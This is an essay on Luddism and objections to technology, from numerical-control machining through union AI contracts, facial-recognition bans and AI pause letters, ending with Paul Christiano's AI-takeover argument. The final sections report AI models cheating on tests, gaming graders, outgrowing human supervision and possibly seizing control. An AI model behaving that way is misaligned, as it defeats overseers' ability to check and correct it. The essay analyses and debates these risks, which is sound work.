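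In the first, record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded its movements, and with them the machinist's knowledge, on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape made copies of the part. General Electric, the Gisholt company and a few smaller firms developed this method in 1946 and 1947. According to Noble, it was as accurate as its rival and needed no programmers or computers.

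The second way, numerical control, bypassed the machinist. A programmer turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded steps that the machine could read. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first such machine in 1952.

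Numerical control won, and Noble gave several ordinary reasons for it. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts whose shapes record-playback couldn't produce. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on the templates and fittings that guided the older machines. Above all, the military funded it, spending at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959 and paying to install more than a hundred machines in its contractors' factories.

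But he thought these reasons were not enough, and found another in what the engineers and managers told him. General Electric had begun its project soon after the biggest strike in its history, which machinists had led. When it demonstrated record-playback to possible customers, one said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had worked on both systems explained that record-playback left control of the machine's speed and output to the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?" Noble also asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators did not write the simpler programs themselves. They gave technical reasons and, once he had answered each one, admitted that they didn't want the operators to write them.

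These conversations are good evidence that managers liked numerical control because it weakened the machinists. It is harder to tell whether that preference changed the outcome. The shapes of aircraft parts explain why the Air Force's contractors needed numerical control, but not why small firms making simpler parts never got the chance to buy record-playback. Noble's argument is strongest on this last point. But the subsidy might explain that too, since manufacturers made what was subsidized, and the company that bought Gisholt and shelved its system was already selling numerical control.

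Managers did not get what they had hoped for on the shop floor. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so the machines needed skilled people beside them. Operators could still turn a dial to slow the cutting, and in some shops Noble found the dials all set to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by writing programs that ran at 130 per cent.

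His comparison of two factories is evidence against his own emphasis on design. The General Electric plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, Norway, had the same types of machine, by then fitted with small computers that let an operator change the program. At Lynn the company did not permit this and often locked the controls. At Kongsberg the operators rearranged programs as they saw fit, and the factory kept their versions once a programmer had approved them. The powerful Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired the government's computing centre to study the technology and had won formal agreements giving it a say in new systems.

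The difference between Lynn and Kongsberg lay in the terms of use and required no redesign. Noble accepted this, and held that relations between workers and employers shape both the design of a technology and its use. That is plausible, but it means that the way people use a technology can undo much of what those relations built into its design.

Noble expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology. One of the better replies came from B. Kuttner, the head of a company in the trade, in a December 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books. Kuttner wrote that most users of numerical control were tiny workshops, which had adopted it because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. An experienced machinist there usually wrote the program as well as running the machine, and so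 gained a skill.

James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, answered that plants with more than a hundred employees held 60 per cent of numerically controlled equipment in 1983, so small shops could not have had the 90 per cent that Kuttner claimed. But the larger plants also held 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no more concentrated in them than machine tools in general were, which supports Kuttner's main point. Fallows himself thought Noble had overstated how far automation must oppress workers.

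Noble's machinist has a complaint like that of the spinner facing the self-acting mule. He might be happy to work an automatic lathe on fair terms, but would have preferred the kind that General Electric dropped. Better terms might give him much of what he wants, as they did at Kongsberg. If they didn't, someone would have to resume developing that other lathe.

### Whether artifacts have politics

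The political theorist Langdon Winner turned this sort of case into a general argument in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" He attacked the view that technology is value-neutral, meaning that a tool is neither good nor bad until somebody uses it, and that the credit or blame belongs to the user. Marx's defence of "machinery as such" comes close to this view.

Winner made two claims. The more modest one is that people can use the design of a thing to settle a political dispute. His most famous example was the bridges over the parkways on Long Island, near New York. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who depended on buses. In another example, Cyrus McCormick installed expensive new moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s to get rid of the skilled iron moulders and their union. The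 machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years, by which time the union was gone.

Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular kind of authority. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, because any government that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it.

Winner (2020) recalls in the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor* that many social scientists dismissed the question as a blunder. They asked why anyone would look for politics in material things when there were class struggles and elections to study. Bernward Joerges argued more specifically in 1999 that the bridge story was bad history. The law closed the parkways to buses and lorries, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology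 in 2014. He argued that the values belonged to Moses, and that anyone inspecting an overpass would find stone and roadway but no values.

A low bridge would keep tall buses off a parkway long after its builder had died and a kinder government had changed the law. However well people ran the parkway, they would have to rebuild the bridge to let those buses through. Winner's argument needs only this lasting effect, so it is compatible with Pitt's point, which is surely right, that a bridge does not want anything.

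The McCormick example supports Winner's argument less well, even if the history is sound. If the moulders had owned the factory, the same machines would just have been bad machines that nobody bought. The politics lay in McCormick's decision to adopt them. It seems better to ask, case by case, whether the harm would survive a change of owner and of rules. If it would, the objection applies to the machine itself and not only to its use.

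### The neo-Luddites

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, thought many modern technologies would fail this test. She had written a book about people injured by asbestos, pesticides, contraceptive devices and radiation. In her manifesto for the magazine Utne Reader, *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), she began her list of principles by stating that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology". She ended the manifesto with a programme for dismantling six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer.

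Glendinning was consistent in her own terms, because she opposed some technologies and favoured others, such as solar and wind power run by local communities. But she deliberately replaced the distinction between a machine and its use with a distinction between kinds of technology. She followed Jerry Mander, who wrote *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television*, in denying that technologies are neutral tools that can serve good or evil depending on who holds them. Some of her objections concerned conditions that people could change, such as toxic chemicals in electronics factories. But she also objected that computers remove people from direct experience of life, which cleaner factories would not have changed.

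The manifesto's account of the original Luddites is selective. It describes people threatened by "the gig mills and shearing frames", the machines the Yorkshire croppers opposed, and leaves out the Midlands knitters, who worked frames for a living. The croppers are certainly the better precedent for her programme, but they only wanted to keep a machine out of their own trade, while she wanted to abolish whole technologies.

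Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote a history of the Luddites in 1995, took up her term and applied it widely. In *The Neo-Luddites* he includes opponents of nuclear power, saboteurs of logging equipment, and American voters who feared that a trade agreement would send their jobs to Mexico. Binfield recommends Sale's history only "cautiously", noting that it reinterprets Luddism as a general resistance to technology.

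Some of Sale's examples are close to the old disputes. At Piparwar, in eastern India, a mining project employed men to load coal onto railway wagons with baskets until late 1990, when the managers brought in mechanical loaders. The workers and some fifteen thousand supporters stopped all loading for ten days. In January the police fired on men who were loading by hand again, killing one, and soon afterwards somebody disabled the machines. The workers lost in the end, as the croppers had. In 1975 pressmen at the *Washington Post*, whose jobs were threatened by computerised typesetting, damaged most of the paper's presses. In Sale's account they damaged the old presses and not the new equipment, so the episode looks more like Hobsbawm's bargaining by riot than a revolt against computers.

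Sale thought the American dockers' union showed what was wrong with settling for terms. The union let the shipping companies bring in containers in return for a guaranteed annual wage for life, whether or not a docker had work. By his account, the companies then cut the workforce by 90 per cent, the union lost its power and the communities around the docks died out. Union leaders later admitted that the deal had been a mistake. The agreement gave individual dockers excellent terms but did nothing for the people who would otherwise have had those jobs after them.

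Sale used both kinds of argument against computers. In a footnote he named two fatal flaws. The first was that large corporations and bureaucracies were using computers for profit and power, and so leading the world to inequality and ecological collapse. This is an objection to who uses computers and why, and Marx could have made it. The second was that computers come between people and the natural world more than almost any other technology, whoever owns them. Only the second objection requires getting rid of computers. Sale also reported Mander's view that there could be no "good" nuclear power station, even with saints in charge, because such a plant is dangerous and centralising by nature.

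The economist Charles Cobb, a sympathiser whom Sale quotes, wrote that the original Luddites had "focused on the particular effects of particular machines", while the neo-Luddites were concerned about how dependence on technology changes a whole society. Sale replied that the Luddites had felt those wider changes too.

In practice most neo-Luddites were less strict than the manifesto. John Davis leaned toward the view that technology was inherently evil, yet spread that view by e-mail. The historian Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, confessed to enjoying films, electricity and even good television, and argued that a neo-Luddite could make such compromises. In April 1996 sympathisers held a Second Luddite Congress at a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* describes a delegate at a modern Luddite congress who called himself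 "one of the enemy" because he worked for an engineering firm. Nobody there regarded him as an enemy, and the reporter found the delegates sceptical of "unrestrained technology", an objection that restraints could meet.

The Unabomber, at the other extreme, killed three people with home-made bombs and demanded the destruction of industrial society. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* reports that Sale found his manifesto "woodenly written", but Sale also wrote in 1995 that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views".

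The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written one of the first chatbots in the 1960s, thought science and technology had become "toxic to our spirit". He called for "a moratorium on progress", adding that if such thoughts were Luddite, then so was he. He wanted researchers to stop producing more science and technology for a while, but did not ask anyone to smash or dismantle what already existed.

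## Objections to particular uses of AI, 2023 to 2026

Most writers who have since taken up the Luddite name against AI ask for less than Weizenbaum's moratorium, but they don't all object to the same thing. The changes that unions and cities have won differ from what these writers ask for.

### The writers who reclaimed the name

Brian Merchant told NPR that real Luddites are "anti-technology being used to exploit people". In a 2026 article, excerpted in the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Luddites: A True History*, he says they fought for things including fair wages, checks on fraud, a dignified working life and a say in how technology is used. The first three are conditions on its use. The last goes a little further, since people with a say may decide to refuse the technology.

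Merchant introduces his list with the words "not all machinery", but its last item is the phrase "hurtful to commonality", from the Yorkshire letter against shearing frames. The list therefore includes one demand to keep machines out, although Merchant presents all of it as a protest against exploitation. He also counts Senator Bernie Sanders as a Luddite, partly for wanting to pause data centre construction, a pause that has little to do with how any employer uses AI.

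*Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (Djangi, 2025) quotes Gavin Mueller, who wrote *Breaking Things at Work*, as saying that AI text and images often strike him as worse than the work of even moderately skilled people. The knitters said much the same about cut-ups. This objection is the most likely to become outdated, though, because better output would answer it without helping displaced illustrators.

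Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), an essay from a Washington think tank, is mainly about who decides how technology is deployed. It defines Luddites as people who refuse to let corporations dictate this, alone or together with the government. The essay accepts that rules for AI development are necessary but asks policymakers to "Regulate deployment, not just development". Some of its proposed rules would set terms of use, such as limits on how employers monitor workers. Others would govern adoption, such as rules on where AI may replace human decision-makers or creative workers. The essay comes closest to rejecting a use of AI when it discusses schools. It warns that pupils who hand their thinking to a chatbot may lose their curiosity, which a fairer contract with the supplier wouldn't prevent.

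Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the tech industry, sounds more radical. In Briarpatch's *Smash the machines*, Paris Marx argues that employers have used new technology less to replace workers than to watch them and speed them up, with Uber and Amazon as the main examples. The essay ends by saying that "we should be ready to smash the machines", but only if companies won't relent and politicians won't regulate. This is Hobsbawm's bargaining by riot. (The essay also wrongly treats the stocking frame as new in the Luddites' time.)

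Other people use the name "Luddite" for a refusal that has little to do with work. In Salon, Andi Zeisler wrote in July 2026 that "Big Tech looted our attention" and that getting it back means rethinking life offline. NPR describes campus Luddite clubs whose members are giving up their smartphones, and a series of events in New York called "The Summer of Ludd" that does without social media. These people are refusing adoption only for themselves, which could not have protected a Luddite cropper, who lost his work to the shearing frame even if he declined to use it.

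### Hollywood's writers

Mueller called the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America (WGA) "a classic Luddite struggle", and it is the closest modern match to the knitters' demands. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the Guild insisted that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", that it can't serve as source material, and that nobody may train AI on scripts the agreement covers. The first demand sounds like a refusal to adopt AI. The Guild repeated it almost word for word in its summary of the deal, as though the writers had won it.

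They had won something else. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints the clauses, which make up Article 72 of the contract:

- Because "neither traditional AI nor GAI is a person", neither counts as a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary material. (GAI is generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.)
- A studio may give a writer an AI draft to work from, but it must disclose where the draft came from.
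- The studio may not treat that draft as existing material when it works out the writer's pay and credit.
- A writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio may not make writing with it a condition of the job.
- Each side reserves its rights on whether studios or AI companies may train models on writers' scripts.

The first clause is a definition, and nothing in Article 72 itself stops a studio from generating a script. The third clause matters most, because rewriting someone else's script pays less than writing a new one. Without it, a studio could generate a screenplay and hire a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate. Under Article 72 the studio must pay that writer the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the supplement that writers get when they start from nothing, so the AI draft saves no money on the fee. The studios also promised not to publish AI material just to get round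 this rule, which doesn't cover previously published material.

By the sorting question, nearly all of the contract's AI provisions concern the terms of use. The writers did not require studios to give up AI, and a studio that paid the full rate and told the truth about its drafts would comply. The ban on compulsory use comes closer to an objection to adoption, but it leaves the choice with each writer. One writer told LAist that the clause allowing voluntary use "is us being open to the future", and added that every writer he knew loathed AI. Writers who would have liked to keep AI out settled for terms, so the contract is better evidence of what they could get than of how they felt.

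The training clause in the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract concerns how a model is made rather than how it is used. It sets no rule on training with writers' work and only preserves the guild's right to argue that such training is prohibited. Many artists have made the same argument in court.

Under the 2023 agreement, the Guild met every major studio to ask about AI. *Written By*, the Guild's magazine, reported that it had seen no evidence of studios generating scripts or assigning writers to AI drafts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the Guild relies largely on studios' disclosures and members' reports, and a well-hidden AI draft would go undetected. It is also impossible to tell how much the pay rule deterred the studios and how much the drafts weren't worth having.

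The WGA's guidance page *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026, tells writers to refuse when a company asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI. A pitch is normally spoken and unpaid, so a transcript would give the company free written material and possibly a way around the rules.

The next agreement, which took effect in May 2026, kept Article 72 but changed one paragraph. Under the memorandum (WGA, 2026), a studio must give the Guild written notice if another company pays it for a licence to train "a public-facing commercially available GAI system" on scripts, and must meet the Guild on request to discuss the licence. The Guild's guidance page describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers", but the memorandum requires only a discussion of remuneration, "if any". The requirement also doesn't cover training by a studio's own affiliates or models used only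 within a company. After three years, writers could expect to hear about some of these licences but still had no power to block them.

### Hollywood's actors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was worried about synthetic performers, AI-generated actors not modelled on any one person. The best known is Tilly Norwood. Before the 2026 negotiations, observers expected the union to ask that any production using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. This "Tilly Tax" would have set terms for using synthetic performers, much like the knitters' full price. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called it a nonstarter because the studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical.

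The studios accepted a rule that is closer to adoption. Under it, they will keep using union actors "overwhelmingly" and will not put a synthetic performer in a role a union actor could play unless it brings "significant additional value". The producer must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic performer also adds that value compared with a digital replica, which is a copy of a real performer who has to consent and be paid. If the talks fail, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the actor's wage.

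The contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator will have to. The studios apparently preferred a vague promise about adoption to an exact price for use. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks the vagueness helps his side because a producer can't know in advance what losing would cost. He also expects each case to take about a month. His argument seems plausible for a small production on a tight schedule, but a large studio could plan around a month-long case.

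The agreement also bars producers from replacing a striking performer with a digital replica, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Ure praised the self-acting mule for weakening strikers in a similar way. The agreement rules out this use of digital replicas without banning the technology itself.

### A newsroom

There is clear evidence that the news organisation Politico broke the AI rules in its journalists' first union contract. The contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially affect the journalists' jobs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

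POLITICO launched two AI tools without doing this, according to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) by NewsGuild, which was on the winning side. The first tool posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of the homepage with no human editing, and nobody corrected their factual errors. The second produced 500-word reports for paying subscribers, which cited journalists' bylined work and sometimes misread it. The arbitrator found that both tools broke the contract, and wrote that AI as used here "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

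These are almost exactly the knitters' complaints about cut-ups. The contract set terms for using AI and did not ban it. But after months of talks about a remedy, management agreed to close the report-builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NABET-CWA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*. Having an editor check every report would presumably have satisfied the oversight rule, but it would also have removed much of the reason for having the tool. A strict enough rule about quality can lead people to reject the technology itself, as a ban on cut-ups might have.

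### The docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockers on the US East and Gulf coasts, objected to the adoption of automation. It had declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, The Maritime Executive reports. The union struck for three days in October 2024 and settled the following January for a 62 per cent pay rise over six years and a mixture of bans and conditions on automation. Most of the machinery covered is cranes, not AI models, but the clauses also cover software.

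The contract published by the employers' alliance USMX bans "fully-automated" terminals and container-handling machines, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", until it expires in September 2030. It also bans remotely operated cranes for unloading ships. An employer who wants other new technology must first negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they don't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to binding arbitration. The union can therefore delay such technology for months but cannot veto it. An employer who breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers.

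The big rail-mounted cranes that stack containers are the hard case, because they can make part of each movement by themselves. An operator who handles only the last part, over a video link, can run several cranes. For new cranes, the contract requires at least one operator per machine whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at once. This rule governs staffing, and it removes much of the saving.

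Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the full text was public, reported that the extra jobs would also come to terminals that already had semi-automated cranes. The published clause leaves the staffing of existing cranes unchanged. Even so, Labor Notes doubted that the deal would protect jobs. Employers had kept adding semi-automated cranes under the earlier protections, and Virginia's port planned to add 36 to its 116. Even with an extra job for each crane, the terminals would need less labour than before. The union's president, Harold Daggett, nonetheless claimed "full protections against automation".

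### Police and face recognition

The distinction between machines and their use also applies where nobody's job is at stake. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Private companies could still use it, and the airport and the port were exempt (Ellis, *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*).

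The supervisors gave two reasons. The first was that the software produced too many false matches and could discriminate by race. A more accurate system, tested on everyone, might address this problem. The second was that the software would "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". A more accurate system would increase that threat, so only the second reason supports a ban regardless of the software's quality.

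Police in San Francisco tried to get round the city's ban on facial recognition by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. Biometric Update, summarising a Washington Post investigation, counts at least five such attempts, none of them successful, and 13 requests by police in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban. San Francisco's police later admitted to six breaches, and a non-profit group sued the city over them in 2024. The Markup had reported in 2021, after examining 17 bans, that police believed they could keep using the technology despite them.

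Six known searches in about five years is few for a large city, which suggests that the ban considerably reduced use. But that count includes only searches that officers recorded or admitted, and former district attorney Chesa Boudin said that police "are using it but not saying they are using it". People in the Spanish Netherlands similarly evaded restrictions by smuggling ribbons.

New York City may go further and restrict private businesses. Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, reported in August that a bill to stop businesses scanning customers' faces had the support of the mayor's administration and most of the City Council. The owner of Madison Square Garden had used the technology to turn away lawyers involved in suits against the venue. A rule against blacklisting lawyers would have stopped that abuse without ending the scanning.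 The bill's supporters want the scanning itself to stop, so they object to the technology's adoption.

Partial success seems normal. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, followed 43 disputes over AI systems, most of them outside union bargaining, and found success "often partial, reversible, or limited in scope". They advise campaigners to treat getting a promised change carried out as a separate fight. Because they picked well-documented and prominent cases, we can't infer from their work how often campaigns succeed.

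### Insiders and delay

One criticism of the union agreements is that they protect people who already have good jobs. The dock contract's promise of protection covers only its own workforce and lasts only for the contract's term. The actors' clause favours union actors. People who might have become dockers in 2035 took no part in the bargaining, and freelance translators who correct machine drafts have no equivalent of Article 72. Gyges's complaint about the croppers applies here too, though none of these clauses excludes women or people who have not served an apprenticeship, as some Luddite demands did.

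Critics can also argue that the rules only postpone job losses and make everyone else worse off. Port operators say that American ports are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). Rules about pay per script also don't create scripts to write. In 2026 the WGA attributed the strain on its health fund to an industry contraction that had reduced the number of jobs, which Article 72 could not prevent.

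The criticism is largely right about who benefits from the dock and Hollywood clauses. It applies less well to Politico, because readers gained from the ban on unchecked summaries, and it doesn't apply to face recognition at all.

Delay can be worthwhile. Ricardo's reassurance about machinery depended on its arriving gradually. Slower change also gives workers time to claim a share of the gains. Since 1960, East Coast shippers have paid dockers a royalty on containers to make up for the work that containers took away, and the latest contract restored it in full. It is debatable whether this was a good bargain for the ports.

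The harder problem will come when the writers' and dockers' contracts expire in 2030. The dockers won their terms with a three-day strike that stopped the ports. Labor Notes reports that employers want automated equipment partly to reduce the effect of strikes, and each semi-automated crane the contract allows makes the next strike a little less costly to them. A union that accepts a machine on good terms has to be strong enough to defend those terms after the machine is in use.

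## Objections to AI development, 2023 to 2026

Unions and city councils can set rules for how people use AI, but a film studio's contract with its writers doesn't stop an AI company from training its next model. People who see the danger in the training itself have mostly written open letters. Readers often remember these letters as more sweeping than they were, so their wording deserves as close a reading as Ned Ludd's.

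### Six months, above GPT-4

The best-known objection is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The institute and its co-signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, that same month. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

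The signatories added that they did "not mean a pause on AI development in general". They wanted companies to keep making existing systems more accurate and reliable, and to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that systems already on the market could stay in use. The pause would therefore not have stopped an employer from replacing copywriters with GPT-4.

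But the signatories also endorsed two standards that, if enforced, might extend the six-month pause for decades. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and that the new rules should make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Their precedents also support both temporary pauses and permanent bans. The staff cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. But a footnote to the letter lists human cloning and eugenics among the technologies that society had paused, and presumably few of the signatories wanted those resumed.

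The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether we should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or risk losing control of our civilisation. Pausing the training of bigger models would have done little about propaganda or jobs in the short run, since GPT-4 could already write advertisements and political posts. A pause fits the worry about control much better.

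More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, but no leading developer paused. In response to the fear that other countries would catch up, the institute said six months was too short for that. This is a reasonable defence of a six-month pause, but not of one that lasts until everybody is confident.

### A ban until two conditions hold

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Unlike the institute's earlier call for a pause, it sets no time limit. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have since signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence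 Ban* (2025) reported that the early signers included Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

The 2023 signatories objected to training any model more powerful than the best one then available, while the 2025 signatories objected to building superintelligence, a level of ability that no system had reached. A company could obey the 2025 ban and still train a larger model every few months, until somebody judged that the next one would be superintelligent. The 2025 signatories did not explain how anyone would make that judgement before the training run. This probably made the statement easier to sign, but it would also make the ban harder to enforce.

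The condition about public support would let voters reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered harmless, because they did not want to lose their jobs to it or simply did not want it. The Future of Life Institute listed economic displacement first among its concerns to the press, ahead of human extinction.

The ban is conditional, but it might never end, because scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe. Someone who wants a delay and someone who hopes for a permanent ban can both sign in good faith, so a signature is poor evidence of which outcome the signer wants.

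By the sorting question, this is an objection to making the machine, since no change in who uses it or on what terms would satisfy the signers. But it covers only one kind of machine, and the signers have named the conditions under which they would drop it. A comparable position in 1812 might have been to accept shearing frames in general but oppose building any above a certain size until Parliament had inspected the design.

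Some organisations object both to AI development and to particular uses. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the ban on superintelligence almost word for word. It also includes rules for products, such as safety tests for chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated material and protection for children. Its endorsers include the protest group Pause AI and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that bargained over synthetic performers. Endorsement commits a union to very little, though, since signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

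### What the companies' own staff asked for

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI itself carries out. They left open whether anyone should use those tools. The blogger thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carries a CNN report, wrongly describes the employees as urging the government to slow AI down.

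The letter had 1,224 signatories at first, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. At the first count, nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed, including its chief executive, compared with about 3 per cent of OpenAI's. Both companies endorsed the letter.

The signers disagreed about what should happen next. One OpenAI employee wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, and another was "not in favor of stopping". A third, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which it had to be for people with such different views to sign it.

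Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He is right about the bridge, but an AI developer that stops has to worry that a rival will continue, and the employees gave that worry as their reason for wanting government help.

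Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. The small master dressers around Huddersfield faced the same problem with shearing frames in 1812.

### People who want it stopped for good

Written demands for a permanent ban on all AI are rare. The American protest group Stop AI, unlike Pause AI, has campaigned for a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it does not target software that reads X-rays. Glendinning's 1990 neo-Luddite manifesto went much further than either group, proposing to dismantle computer technologies altogether.

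In *Stop!*, an angry plea, the investor Ralston (2026) begs everyone building frontier AI to stop before a self-improving model takes control. But he wants researchers to keep developing specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and he would like companies to spread existing AI more widely. His position is nearly the reverse of the Luddites' in the corrected account, where they objected to how machines were used, because he wants more adoption and less invention. A taxi driver might object more to the adoption of self-driving cars than to frontier research.

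Total rejection of AI is easier to find in graffiti. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes vandals who left the slogan "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. In Amsterdam, activists threw balloons full of acid at a data centre under construction. Posters at marches make three different complaints, showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for how much water chatbots use. The Luddites' letters named a machine, an owner and usually a remedy, but a slogan on a wall names none of these, so readers can't tell whether its writer would accept less than it demands.

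### The argument from loss of control

Most people who want to stop or pause AI development rely on some version of the argument that developers could lose control of a very capable AI. Paul Christiano gave the strongest recent version in November 2026, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and then on a podcast. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke for himself.

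Christiano began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that a president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen who took on the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

His case has roughly four steps:

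- **Speed.** AI companies are close to having AI do their research. On the podcast, which Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, transcribes, he gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.
- **Goals.** Training rewards a model for getting high scores, and a model can get them without wanting what its makers want. Hinton, as Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports, told the same audience that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Some models already cheat on their tests.
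- **Supervision.** People check a model's work in order to correct it, which gets harder once the model is cleverer than they are. Hinton compared it to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.
- **Theft.** When things start to go wrong, a company will want to slow down. But if its security is weak, a rival can steal the model or the methods and race ahead, so slowing down will not help.

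Christiano concluded from the last step that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. Algorithms are ideas, so they are easier to steal than a building full of computers. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He thought fixing security might take six to twelve months, and admitted that few people shared his view.

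The most alarming forecast in the debate led to a demand for a pause of about a year on one kind of research. Better terms of use would not address Christiano's concern, because he thinks a model can be dangerous even if no customer has used it. Good security would address the risk of theft, but he would still need a way to control the model. According to Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current method better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out how to do it along the way.

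The steps about goals and supervision are the best supported, since researchers have watched models cheat and an expert's work is hard to check. The numbers are much less well supported. Christiano put the risk of takeover at about 10 per cent over the next year, and at roughly 50 per cent over three years if development goes on at full speed. Nobody can calculate such figures, and he did not claim to have done so. A model that games its graders has learned to get a high score by means its makers did not want. Reasonable people still disagree on the main question, which is whether much more capable models would generalise this into seizing control of whatever stands in their way, even to the point of taking over a country.

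### Critics of that argument

Luccioni and LaCroix reject the argument almost entirely. They call the fear of AI a "moral panic", and an odd one, because it is often spread by the heads of the companies that sell AI. They argue that saying your software could end civilisation advertises its power and so raises its market value, while drawing public attention away from harms that have already happened. They also think that superintelligence may never exist.

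The point about motives is a good reason to be suspicious of a chief executive who warns of catastrophe while raising money. It works less well against Christiano, who sits on an OpenAI board but wants the companies to give up the research that keeps them ahead of each other. A warning can also be true even if it is profitable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of new results in mathematics in about a month this autumn, which Christiano gave as a reason for changing his mind. These results do not show that a system would try to take over, but they make "hype" a poor explanation of why researchers are worried about how capable the systems are becoming.

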